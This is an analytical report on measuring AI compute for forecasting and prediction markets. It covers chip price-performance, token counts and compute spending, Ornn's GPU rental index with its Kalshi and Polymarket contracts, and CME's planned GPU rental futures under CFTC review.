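| Chip | Assumed price | GigaFLOP/s per dollar, BF16 | GigaFLOP/s per dollar, fastest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 26 | 26 (BF16) |
| H100 | $30,000 | 33 | 66 (FP8) |
| B200 | $40,000 | 56 | 225 (FP4) |

The A100 and the B200 came out about four and a half years apart. Price-performance doubled in that time in BF16, but rose almost ninefold with each chip using its fastest format. A forecaster could report a doubling time of either four years or a year and a half from the same chips and prices.

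List prices can mislead as well. If a shortage pushed the street price of an H100 to $40,000, it would deliver 25 gigaFLOP/s per dollar in BF16, slightly less than the A100 at its assumed price. Discounts for large buyers raise the performance per dollar, but their terms are usually confidential.

Inflation matters less, but it can decide a close case. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI adjusts its cost figures to 2023 dollars using the US consumer price index. With inflation of 3% a year, a run that cost $1.05 billion in 2026 would be listed as $960 million. Manifold's rules do not mention inflation, so a trader could argue for either figure.

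Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year and training cost by a factor of 2.4, so the number of operations developers get per dollar has roughly doubled each year. GPU prices have improved much more slowly. Lower precision and better utilisation may explain some of the difference, but the growth rates for compute and cost cover different years and models.

### What an outsider can check

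Cloud rental cost is the easiest of the three to check because rental prices are public, and exchanges have begun to list contracts on indexes of them. The chip-hours are harder to find, but an outsider can estimate them from the operation count. Amortised cost is closer to what an owner pays, but calculating it also requires the purchase price and useful life of the chips. Nobody outside the company can check full development cost, because it depends on payroll records, the value of employees' shares and the number of failed runs.

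A company's own cost figure can mislead even when it is honest. DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes salaries, data, and earlier research and trial runs. It is also far less than the price of the cluster, which would be about $75 million at $30,000 per chip plus 23% for networking, because the final run used those chips for only 57 days.

At a larger developer, the final run may be an even smaller part of the total. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training GPT-4.5 cost about 6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025.

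For a market, I would use the rental measure and fix the hourly price in the contract, together with the chip, its speed and the utilisation. Otherwise an old model could cross the threshold just because rental prices rose. With an H100 at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, $1 billion always equals 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The contract then depends only on training compute, so its writer might as well set the threshold in FLOP.

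## Google's monthly token count and other measures of deployment

Inference means running a trained model to respond to requests, and there is no standard public count of the operations it requires. The best-known substitute is the number of tokens that Google says it processes each month. *I/O 2026*, by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026), gives the latest total in the table below and the figures for the two previous Mays. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports the two announcements in between.

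| Announced | Tokens per month |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion |
| Mid-2025 | 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion |

Google's monthly token count doubled within about two months in mid-2025, then rose by only a third before October. A forecast that extrapolated from the doubling would have been far too high.

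With its quarterly results, Google also gives a narrower figure, the number of tokens per minute that pass through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use Google's models). It was 7 billion in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), and over 10 billion a quarter later, according to the investor Tunguz in *Google's 52x AI Growth* (2026). Pichai put it at roughly 19 billion in May 2026. It was 22 billion for the second quarter, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*, and on 28 October Google announced nearly 32 billion, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

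At 19 billion tokens a minute, the API would process about 820 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is a quarter of the total for May 2026, if that total includes API traffic. At 32 billion tokens a minute, it would process 1.4 quadrillion in 30 days, more than Google's monthly total a year earlier.

### What Google counts

Google describes the total in its chart as tokens processed "across our surfaces", which presumably covers Search, the Gemini app and other products as well as the API. TechRepublic's *AI Helps Alphabet Shatter $100B Revenue Record* (2025) instead attributes the October 2025 total to Google's "AI infrastructure". The difference could affect a market because cloud customers can run another company's model on Google's chips, and those tokens don't necessarily pass through a Google product.

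The description also does not specify which tokens count within a single request. Suppose a user pastes in a document of 10,000 tokens, and a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before giving a 200-token answer. The request comes to 200 tokens if only the visible answer counts, 5,200 if the hidden reasoning counts too, and 15,200 if the input is also included.

Counting cached text can make an even larger difference. An AI agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step of a task. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the agent submits 2.55 million in total. The developer can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the model's intermediate results for the earlier text, but a count that includes this cached text would still be about 25 times higher than one that doesn't.

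Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May. If Google includes internal use in its monthly total, the May rate would be about 3% of that total.

The Decoder argues that Google's monthly token count mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage or practical value. Even for a market on compute, where usage and value don't matter, the count is a flawed measure because the amount of computation per token varies.

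### From tokens to operations

Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter in the rule for training. For text that is not cached, this gives:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Google has not disclosed how many parameters its main Gemini models have. The table shows the formula's results for two of Google's monthly totals at different average model sizes. The middle row uses DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters.

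| Average active parameters | 1.3 quadrillion tokens | 3.2 quadrillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 37 billion | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 billion | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

If Google's models averaged 100 billion active parameters, Google would have used more operations in a month of 2026 than xAI used to train Grok 4, but at an average of 10 billion, it would have taken nearly eight months to use that many. We can't determine from the token count alone which average is closer to the true one.

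The average number of active parameters has to be weighted by tokens. If Google sends 90% of its tokens through a model with 10 billion active parameters and the rest through one with 200 billion, the average is 29 billion, and the larger model accounts for 69% of the compute. A small shift in traffic between the two would change the compute considerably without changing the token count. Pichai encouraged such a shift in May, when he told companies how much they could save by moving 80% of their work from other leading models to the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash.

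Costs also suggest that tokens have grown faster than the resources used to process them. Tunguz reports a 52-fold rise in Gemini's tokens over a year and a 78% fall in serving costs. If the fall refers to the cost per token, the total cost of serving Gemini rose about 11-fold. Better chips and software could explain part of the fall, so it doesn't show how much smaller the models became.

Converting operations into a number of chips also requires assuming a utilisation rate. Spread over a month, 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP is an average of 10^20 FLOP/s. At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, that would take about 250,000 chips at 40% utilisation, or a million at 10%. Low utilisation is common when a model generates text, because memory bandwidth limits the speed. Chips can process input text faster, since all of it is available at once. Two services with the same token count and the same model could therefore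 need very different numbers of chips.

A market on tokens is still possible, provided traders understand that it measures tokens. The API figure suits this better than the monthly total, because Google has been giving it with its quarterly results and it excludes Google's own products. But Google rounds it, and the October figure was only "nearly" 32 billion. Google also described that figure as 40% higher than in the previous quarter, while the rounded numbers give 45%. The rules could say:

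*The contract settles on the number of tokens per minute that Google gives for its first-party model APIs with its results for the fourth quarter of 2027. Words such as "over" and "nearly" do not change the number. If Google gives no figure within 30 days of those results, the contract is void.*

### Chip sales, gigawatts and spending

A question writer could also turn to hardware or money. These are three of the available measures:

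| Measure | Publisher | How often | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Nvidia | Every quarter | Annual accounts |
| Gigawatts that OpenAI operates | OpenAI | No fixed schedule | None |
| Division of OpenAI's compute spending | Epoch AI | No fixed schedule | None |

Nvidia's revenue would be the easiest measure to settle a market on, but it is a poor measure of deployment because it includes chips for training as well as inference, and for every kind of buyer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Google also runs models on its own TPUs, so a surge in Gemini traffic might not show up in Nvidia's sales.

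Revenue is also a poor measure of computing power. At $30,000 for an H100 and $40,000 for a B200, $1 billion buys 33,000 H100s or 25,000 B200s, but the B200s are as fast as 57,000 H100s. There is also a delay between a chip's sale and its use, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters.

Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that an "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by renting Nvidia's chips from cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI, but Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether it accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

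The 9.5-fold growth in OpenAI's power capacity is the company's own figure. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. If Friar rounded each number to the nearest tenth, the growth could have been anywhere from 7.4-fold to 13-fold.

Friar doesn't define the gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power. If they refer to total facility power, the IT power is smaller by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's cloud spending. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. A market on OpenAI's growth in 2025 would therefore settle at 4.5-fold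 using the power estimates and 3.2-fold using the spending estimates.

In 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its 10-gigawatt compute goal in the United States, years ahead of schedule. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, so the total evidently includes capacity that was not yet running. A prediction market on OpenAI's "compute capacity" could have paid out on this announcement unless its rules required the capacity to be operational.

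Cloud partners complicate comparisons between companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computation and books all the revenue. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI did not pay for the computation and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it counts similar requests as part of Anthropic's compute but not OpenAI's. It estimates that this choice may change a company's total by 10–25%.

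### How much goes to serving customers

Unlike gigawatts and chip sales, spending estimates separate inference from research and training, but they rest on patchy evidence. Epoch AI used press reports to divide OpenAI's 2024 compute spending into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI attributes only about a tenth of the full $5 billion for research and training that year to the final training runs of released models.

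Inference was therefore about 26% of the $6.8 billion total. For 2025, OpenAI's reported cloud spending was $16.3 billion. Subtracting the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives for research and training leaves $7.3 billion, or 45%, for inference. This is a rough estimate, because the $9 billion was a projection and the cloud spending comes from a later report.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 provide a partial check. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments are close to the reported cloud spending, although they may include other things. A market on "OpenAI's 2025 revenue" could have settled on either the $13.07 billion in the accounts or the figure of more than $20 billion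 in Friar's post. The larger figure is annualised, meaning that it projects a recent rate of sales over a full year.

A better source may come from Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. That is at most 27% of the compute bill, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost up to another $640 million, which would raise the share to 34%.

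If Anthropic lists its shares in the United States, it will have to publish accounts every quarter. A market could then settle on its cost of serving customers, as long as Anthropic keeps reporting it the same way. The company calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them, so a change of method could look like a change in use.

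### When training means running the model

Any such division also depends on what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks using the same kind of computation it uses to answer customers. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. If a developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it generates eight attempts for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 16 out of every 22 operations, or 73%.

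Generation's share of chip time can be higher still. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips run at 40% utilisation during training and 10% while generating text. Generation then takes 57% of the time even if the developer trains on every attempt, so a training run can consist largely of inference.

Google's latest TPUs come in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Counting inference chips would not reliably measure deployment, because a developer could also use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning or to write synthetic training data.

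Such uses could come to take more compute than serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts how a leading company will divide its compute in 2027. About 20% goes to serving outside customers and 20% to training runs. Another 20% goes to generating synthetic data and 5–10% to running AI systems that automate research, so the company would use more compute running models for its own purposes than for customers. Most of the rest goes to research experiments, which may include more inference.

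Some work belongs in both categories. Google's engineers use Gemini 3.5 Flash to write code, and Pichai says that this heavy use helped Google improve the model. The same tokens served a user and contributed to development. A question about deployment has to put them on one side or the other, for example:

*Deployment compute means all operations used to answer requests from people and organisations outside the developer, whether or not they pay. It includes requests that a cloud partner handles. It excludes use by the developer's own staff, evaluations, synthetic data generation and attempts during reinforcement learning.*

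Anthropic's cost of serving customers comes closest to this definition, but it is measured in dollars and leaves out free users. Google's API count excludes most internal use, but it also excludes Gemini use through Search or Google's app.

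## Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on GPU rental prices

A contract on the hourly rental price of a GPU can settle within a week, while a question about a training run may stay unresolved for years until someone publishes a figure. The index company Ornn publishes daily rental prices for several Nvidia chips, and in 2026 traders on Kalshi and Polymarket began betting real money on those prices. The contracts' rules are short and mostly clear. Their weakness is that outsiders cannot fully check how Ornn calculates the prices from private deals.

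### How Ornn builds its index

Large customers usually negotiate their rent privately, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what they pay. Advertised prices also vary widely. BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026) lists H100 prices from about $2.50 an hour on some decentralised platforms to more than $12 at major cloud providers.

The Ornn Compute Price Index tracks prices in dollars per GPU-hour, with separate values for the A100, the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more memory), the B200 and some smaller chips. According to Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*, the index uses "real trades" instead of scraped offers, surveys or estimates. A press release carried by Markets Media describes it as built "only from printed transactions", meaning recorded deals. In April 2026, traders were betting on whether the H100 index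 would end the month above various levels from $1.67 to $1.95, all well below the cheapest advertised price in BriefGlance's range. Negotiated discounts could explain the gap, and so could a sample with many cheap providers.

Ornn adjusts the prices for hardware configuration, provider and the setting in which the customer uses the chips. This makes deals easier to compare, but Ornn has to estimate the size of each adjustment. If it takes 20 cents off a $2.60 deal because the chips came with an unusually fast network, the index records $2.40 even though the customer paid $2.60.

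The averaging method can matter even more. Suppose Ornn records three H100 deals in one day: 1,000 chips at $2.20, 50 at $3.00 and 10 at $4.00. The simple average is $3.07 and the median is $3.00, but the average weighted by the number of chips is $2.25. A contract on "above $2.50" would pay out under the simple average or the median, but not under the weighted average. The weighting also determines how easily a trader could move the index by renting a few chips at an inflated price. Ornn calls its index "manipulation-resistant", but neither its home page nor BriefGlance's account of its April announcement includes an averaging formula, the providers' names or any mention of an outside auditor.

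Some competitors publish more about their methods. CF Benchmarks (2026), an index company, issued an 18-page methodology for its H100 index in July, with a version history and a section on expert judgement. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with surveys. Surveys and observed prices are weaker evidence than completed deals, so traders have to choose between an index with better data and one with a more fully published method.

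Ornn also has a commercial interest in the market it measures. It operates an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of compute, according to theCUBE, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Ornn was building a wider marketplace. Running an exchange gives Ornn direct access to deals, but it makes an independent check on the index more important.

### What Kalshi's contracts pay on

Kalshi's contracts also appear on the brokerage app Robinhood. Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026* lists several strikes, the price levels against which the index is compared. A Yes contract on "above $1.95" pays a dollar if Ornn's value, rounded to the cent, is higher than $1.95, so a value of $1.954 loses and $1.956 wins. Revisions after expiry do not count. The contract settles on the value for April 30, although "by" in the title could suggest that the price only has to pass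 the strike at some point before then.

If Ornn has published no data by the expiry date, every strike resolves No, except any contract on "No data". This rule is unambiguous but can produce absurd results. Suppose the H100 has never rented for less than $1.80, and there is a 3% chance that Ornn's data will be missing. A contract on "above $1.00" is then worth at most 97 cents, and someone who bought No for three cents would collect a dollar if the data were missing, even if the H100 still rented for more than $1.80. Settling on the last published value or refunding all stakes would avoid this.

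The rules forbid trading by employees of the index company and by anyone with material non-public information about the price. The second ban, read literally, covers a cloud company that has just signed a large rental deal. Such companies also have the best reason to hedge, by taking a position that pays out when a change in rents hurts them.

Other Kalshi contracts settle on an average. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes one on whether the H200's average price over August would be above $5. A Yes contract cost 30 cents on 6 August. An average is harder to manipulate than a single day's value, because changing one day's value by $3.10 moves a 31-day average by only 10 cents.

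### Polymarket's touch contracts

Polymarket has offered contracts that pay if the index reaches a set level on any day. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's trades, reproduces the rules of one that ran until 31 May 2026. Under those rules, a contract on a high price resolves Yes if any finalised daily value of the H100 index is equal to or above the level. An "above" contract on Kalshi requires a value higher than the level.

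A daily value becomes final when Ornn publishes the next day's value. If some values are still not final 14 days after the end date, the market resolves on the data available then. Revisions count until all the values are final, but they cannot disqualify a value that Ornn has already published. An upward revision can therefore turn a No into a Yes on a high-price contract, but a downward revision cannot reverse a Yes. It is unclear whether a value above the level counts if Ornn corrects it the same evening, because the value was never final, but under the rules a revision cannot disqualify a "previously published data point".

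Here is an invented week for the H100, with a level of $2.50:

| Day | Ornn's value |
|---|---|
| Monday | $2.35 |
| Tuesday | $2.42 |
| Wednesday | $2.56 |
| Thursday | $2.48 |
| Friday | $2.40 |

A Kalshi contract on the Friday value resolves No, because that value, $2.40, is below $2.50. A contract on the week's average also resolves No, because the average is $2.44. The Polymarket contract resolves Yes, because Wednesday's value became final when Ornn published Thursday's. If Ornn raised Friday's value to $2.55 the following Tuesday, after publishing Saturday's, none of the three results would change.

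The same forecast should therefore produce different prices on the two sites. Suppose the index is below $2.50 and is as likely to rise as to fall on any day. Once it touches $2.50, it has about an even chance of finishing above that level, so the chance of touching it is roughly twice the chance of finishing above it. A price of 30 cents on Kalshi would be consistent with about 60 cents on Polymarket, and the gap would not mean that traders on the two sites disagree about where the index is heading.

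The H200 index reached $7.01 in May 2026 but averaged $4.55 for the month, according to *January 2027* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A touch contract at $6 could have paid that month, while a contract on the monthly average being above $6 would have lost.

Polymarket also lists year-end brackets, which pay if the index ends the year within a given range. As with Kalshi's single-date contracts, an earlier peak does not affect the payout.

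### The April prices that could not all be right

Robinhood showed these prices for the H100 contracts that expired on 30 April:

| Strike | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| Above $1.67 | 92 cents |
| Above $1.82 | 93 cents |
| Above $1.84 | 96 cents |
| Above $1.91 | 63 cents |
| Above $1.95 | 92 cents |

An H100 that rents for more than $1.95 also rents for more than $1.91, so "above $1.91" must be at least as likely as "above $1.95". Yet it was 29 cents cheaper. If both prices were available, a trader could buy Yes on "above $1.91" for 63 cents and No on "above $1.95" for 8 cents, or 71 cents in total. The pair would always pay at least a dollar:

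| Index at settlement | Yes on "above $1.91" | No on "above $1.95" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.91 or less | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $1.92 to $1.95 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| $1.96 or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader would make at least 29 cents on every pair, before fees. Such an offer normally doesn't stay open for long, so probably nobody could still buy at 63 cents.

The most likely explanation is a stale last-trade price. Suppose someone buys "above $1.91" for 63 cents on Monday, when the index is at $1.92. On Wednesday, the index rises to $2.05 and someone else buys "above $1.95" for 92 cents. If nobody has traded the first contract since Monday, an app that displays the last trade still shows 63 cents, even though sellers now want 95 cents or more. Robinhood warns that its live data may be delayed or incorrect, and these prices may have stayed up after trading ended.

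A thin order book, one with few open offers to buy or sell, can produce the same pattern. If only ten contracts are for sale at 63 cents, the guaranteed profit is $2.90 before fees, which few traders would bother with. Thin books also have wide gaps between the best offers to buy and to sell. If buyers offer 92 cents and sellers want 96, consecutive trades can differ by four cents even though nobody has changed their opinion. That could explain why "above $1.84" appeared more likely than "above $1.67".

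The prices in Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Dec 31, 2026*, which seem to date from late June, have a smaller inconsistency. "Above $6.09" was at 17 cents, while "above $5.79" was at 16. Exploiting the difference would have tied up 99 cents for six months to earn one cent, less than it would earn at 4% interest. More strangely, "above $5.19" was at 85 cents and "above $5.49" at 27, which implies a 58% chance that the H200's price would finish the year within that 30-cent range. That is hard to believe, because the index had fallen from a peak of $7.01 in May to between $3.47 and $3.78 in mid-June.

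Anyone quoting a price from these markets should check the time of the last trade and the current bids and asks. The midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask is usually a better guide than the last trade, but not when the gap between them is as wide as 30 cents.

### How much money is behind the prices

The usual trading volume figures come from the data company Allium. *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices* (Denk and Shehdula, 2026) used data that Allium collected in late July. Roberts quotes totals of $4.4 million on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket through 27 July. Kalshi's contracts covered five chips, and Polymarket's covered three.

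The Kalshi figure is notional volume, which normally counts each contract at its full one-dollar payout, so buying a contract for ten cents adds a dollar to the total. If the Polymarket figure counts the money that changed hands, the fifteenfold difference between the sites is exaggerated.

Open positions give a better idea of how much traders have at stake. Kalshi had about 517,000 contracts outstanding, which could pay out at most $517,000. Polymarket had $125,000 in cash behind its positions. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month at $2.75 an hour costs about $2 million, so a 25% price increase would add about $500,000 to the customer's bill, roughly the most that all of Kalshi's outstanding contracts could pay. The Polymarket contract that ended in May had only $829 of volume from 20 traders, according to Struct, and a typical trade was worth less than $20.

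Trading remained thin in August. Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026) cites a Bloomberg column that put the volume of Kalshi's most popular August contract at just over $100,000. Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, notes that this figure covers one contract, while Allium's covers all of them. By either measure, the market was too small for a large AI company to hedge its costs there.

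### Did traders predict the price?

Allium examined six weekly B200 markets and found that, two days before settlement, the price implied by Kalshi's contracts differed from the final value by a median of 10%. For a rental price of $6, that is 60 cents, twice the 30-cent gap between strikes in the December H200 contract.

Allium also found that the forecasts were within 2.2% of the current index value, so someone who copied that value would have missed by about as much as the traders did. This doesn't prove that the traders were bad forecasters, because if the index moves unpredictably, the current value is the best forecast and the 10% error mainly measures how much the index moves in two days. Six markets are far too few to tell whether traders' forecasts improve on the current value.

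The result makes Kalshi's forward curves less impressive. Kalshi introduced these curves in July for the B200, H200 and A100 to show the expected rent at future dates. Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026) reproduces Kalshi's claim that they have "wisdom-of-the-crowd accuracy". Roberts reports that the curves suggested fairly constant prices. Traders who had thought carefully about supply and demand might have produced such a curve, but traders who copied the dashboard would have produced one too.

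Longer forecasts are harder still. In June, FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the H200 would average above $3.50 in January 2027, reasoning that newer chips would have replaced it for the most demanding work by then. By 17 August the index was at $4.99. The forecast may still prove right, but the reasoning about ageing hardware did not help predict prices over the summer.

### The rise from March to August

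The price implied by Kalshi's H100 contracts rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in August, according to *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026), published by the data company Dune. Armani gives the rise as roughly 55%, while the rounded prices give 62%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a rise from $1.74 to $2.70 would be 55%.

An implied price is estimated from contract prices rather than from what people paid to rent GPUs. One common method is to find the rental price at which a Yes contract would cost 50 cents. If "above $2.70" costs 60 cents and "above $2.80" costs 40, the implied price is about $2.75. This method fails on the April contracts, because none of them cost less than 50 cents. Armani used only strikes that had traded, and for some weeks he had too few to calculate a price.

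The size of the increase in B200 rental prices depends heavily on the starting date. Armani reports a rise of nearly 80% since March. But Tunguz gives an Ornn price of $2.31 for early March, and by 17 August the index had reached $6.17, a rise of 167%. Armani's series may start later in March, after prices had begun to jump. A contract on the percentage change in rental prices would have to name both dates and the index values to use.

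The choice of chip matters just as much. A B200 does dense 16-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. In early March it rented for only about 1.4 times as much, so computation was much cheaper on the B200. By August it rented for 2.2 times as much, and that advantage had almost disappeared. A market on "the price of compute" would therefore have shown a far larger rise if it tracked B200 rents than if it tracked H100 rents.

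### What a higher rent reveals about AI

Armani takes rising rents as a sign that demand is growing faster than the supply of chips and data centres. Falling rents would mean that capacity was growing faster than customers could use it, which would make the industry's spending harder to justify. He compares such a fall to the late 1990s, when the price of fibre-optic capacity collapsed and ruined companies that had borrowed to build it.

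Rents are a reasonable early indicator of such a change, but it is hard to tell what caused any particular movement. Tunguz points out that major model releases since September 2025 preceded or coincided with jumps in the B200's price. This fits a surge in demand, but releases are frequent. If there were one every month, about half of all jumps would come within two weeks after a release by chance.

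A delay in chip production can also raise rents, even if nobody wants more computation than before. For example, if rents rise 60% and customers respond by renting 20% fewer hours, total spending rises 28% while the amount of computation falls. Traders can't tell this apart from a boom in use by looking at rents alone. A falling H200 rent doesn't necessarily mean a glut either, because customers might be moving to better chips.

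A change in the sample can also move the index. Suppose half of the recorded deals come from a provider that charges $2 and half from one that charges $3, for an average of $2.50. If the cheaper provider sells out and signs no new deals, the average rises to $3, although neither provider has raised its price. That rise reflects scarcity, but the average would rise just as much if the cheaper provider stopped sharing its data, which would have nothing to do with AI. SemiAnalysis designed its index to resist jumps of this kind. Ornn may adjust for them too, since it says it allows for differences between providers, but outsiders cannot tell how well any adjustment works.

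These movements may have little effect on the largest AI developers. Smalera (2026) argues in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* that they signed contracts that took them out of the hourly market years ago. For companies with longer commitments, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of one-year H100 rents, based on surveys of providers and customers. The hourly index is more relevant to smaller companies that rent chips as they need them.

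Polymarket's traders thought a collapse in rents was unlikely. In mid-August they gave a 65% chance that the B200's rent would end the year below $6.00, slightly below its level at the time, and a 5% chance that it would end below $3.50. That 5% looks low for a chip whose rent had more than doubled in six weeks that spring, and it came from bets totaling very little money.

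## CME's GPU rental futures and the American regulator's review

The markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are too small for a large AI company to hedge its GPU rental costs there. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, planned to open a bigger market on 5 October 2026, with futures on the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. The CFTC, which regulates American futures exchanges, has since delayed the launch twice, mainly because it is unsure whether anyone can measure those rents reliably.

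The buyer and seller of a futures contract agree today on a price for a later date. CME's contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers computing time. If the index ends above the agreed price, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and if it ends below, the buyer pays the seller. Kalshi's contracts pay at most a dollar each, but a futures contract gains or loses value with every cent the index moves.

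### A month's rent in one contract

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and another for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. Traders quote prices per GPU-hour, so a one-cent change is worth $7.30 per contract. CME planned to list 36 consecutive months at a time, so the first set would have run from October 2026 to September 2029.

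The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives Silicon Data's prices as about $2.77 an hour for the H100 and $5.86 for the B200. At those prices, the contracts are worth:

H100: 730 × $2.77 = $2,022

B200: 730 × $5.86 = $4,278

An AI company that plans to rent 1,000 H100s next March could buy 1,000 March contracts at $2.77 per GPU-hour. If the index settles at $3.40, the company receives 63 cents on each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or about $460,000. That is nearly as much as all of Kalshi's outstanding compute contracts could have paid in late July.

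The hedge works perfectly only if the company's own rent rises by the same 63 cents. If its provider charges 90 cents more, the bill rises by $657,000, and the hedge leaves $197,000 of that uncovered. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, gives the example of a company that rents H200s in one region and has to hedge with an H100 or B200 index based on other places and terms.

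Companies have good reason to want even imperfect protection against price swings. According to Al Bayan, the hourly rent for an H100 reached $8 in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025.

CME's futures prices extend up to three years ahead, but they may differ from the rents that traders expect. For a commodity that people can store, such as gold, today's price largely determines the futures price, because a trader can buy the gold now and sell it later. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. Chmiel cites a working paper which concludes that compute futures instead reflect the expected rent plus a risk premium. If traders expect a rent of $2.50 in 2028 but cloud companies sell at $2.30 to lock in their income, a forecast based on the futures price would be 8% too low.

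### How Silicon Data measures the rent

In its May press release announcing the plan, CME Group (2026) describes Silicon Data's indexes as daily benchmarks of on-demand rates. On-demand customers rent chips by the hour and can stop at any time. Neither the press release nor the contract notice gives the averaging formula, the names of the providers or the share of prices that come from completed deals rather than price lists. The notice also doesn't specify whether a contract settles on the index's last value of the month or on an average.

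The choice of on-demand rates matters because large customers usually reserve chips for months or years under private agreements. If a shortage raised on-demand rates by 40% but the price of new one-year agreements by only 10%, a cloud company that sells mostly one-year agreements would lose far more on its hedge than it gained from customers.

Silicon Data's main backer in the project is DRW, a trading firm. DRW plans to have three teams trading compute and has decided to trade the Silicon Data products, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays American and British reports. DRW would be betting on an index published by a company it backs. This makes the missing details of the index's formula more important, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

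### The CFTC's doubts

By law, American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify this itself or ask the CFTC for approval. For cash-settled contracts, the CFTC's guidance calls for a settlement price that is reliable, public and timely, and that comes from a market with enough trading to make manipulation difficult.

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published in August, explains why compute may not meet this standard. Companies mostly agree on prices in private, so outsiders see little of the market. A few dominant companies may be able to move prices. An hour on one provider's H100 also isn't interchangeable with an hour on another's, because the location, network and contract terms differ. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, had used almost the same words as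 the CFTC to argue for an index rather than for caution, saying in CME's May press release that prices "vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures".

The CFTC's hardest question is whether to allow a contract that settles on data the agency "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil". The parties to a private rental deal usually want to keep the price secret. Markets that settle on Epoch AI's estimates also depend on data that is hard to verify, but Epoch AI publishes notes on where its figures come from.

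The CFTC also asked how to stop a cloud provider from moving the index on purpose. A provider could change its advertised price or shift chips to or from a marketplace that the index company monitors. It could also make or refuse deals during the hours when the index company collects its data.

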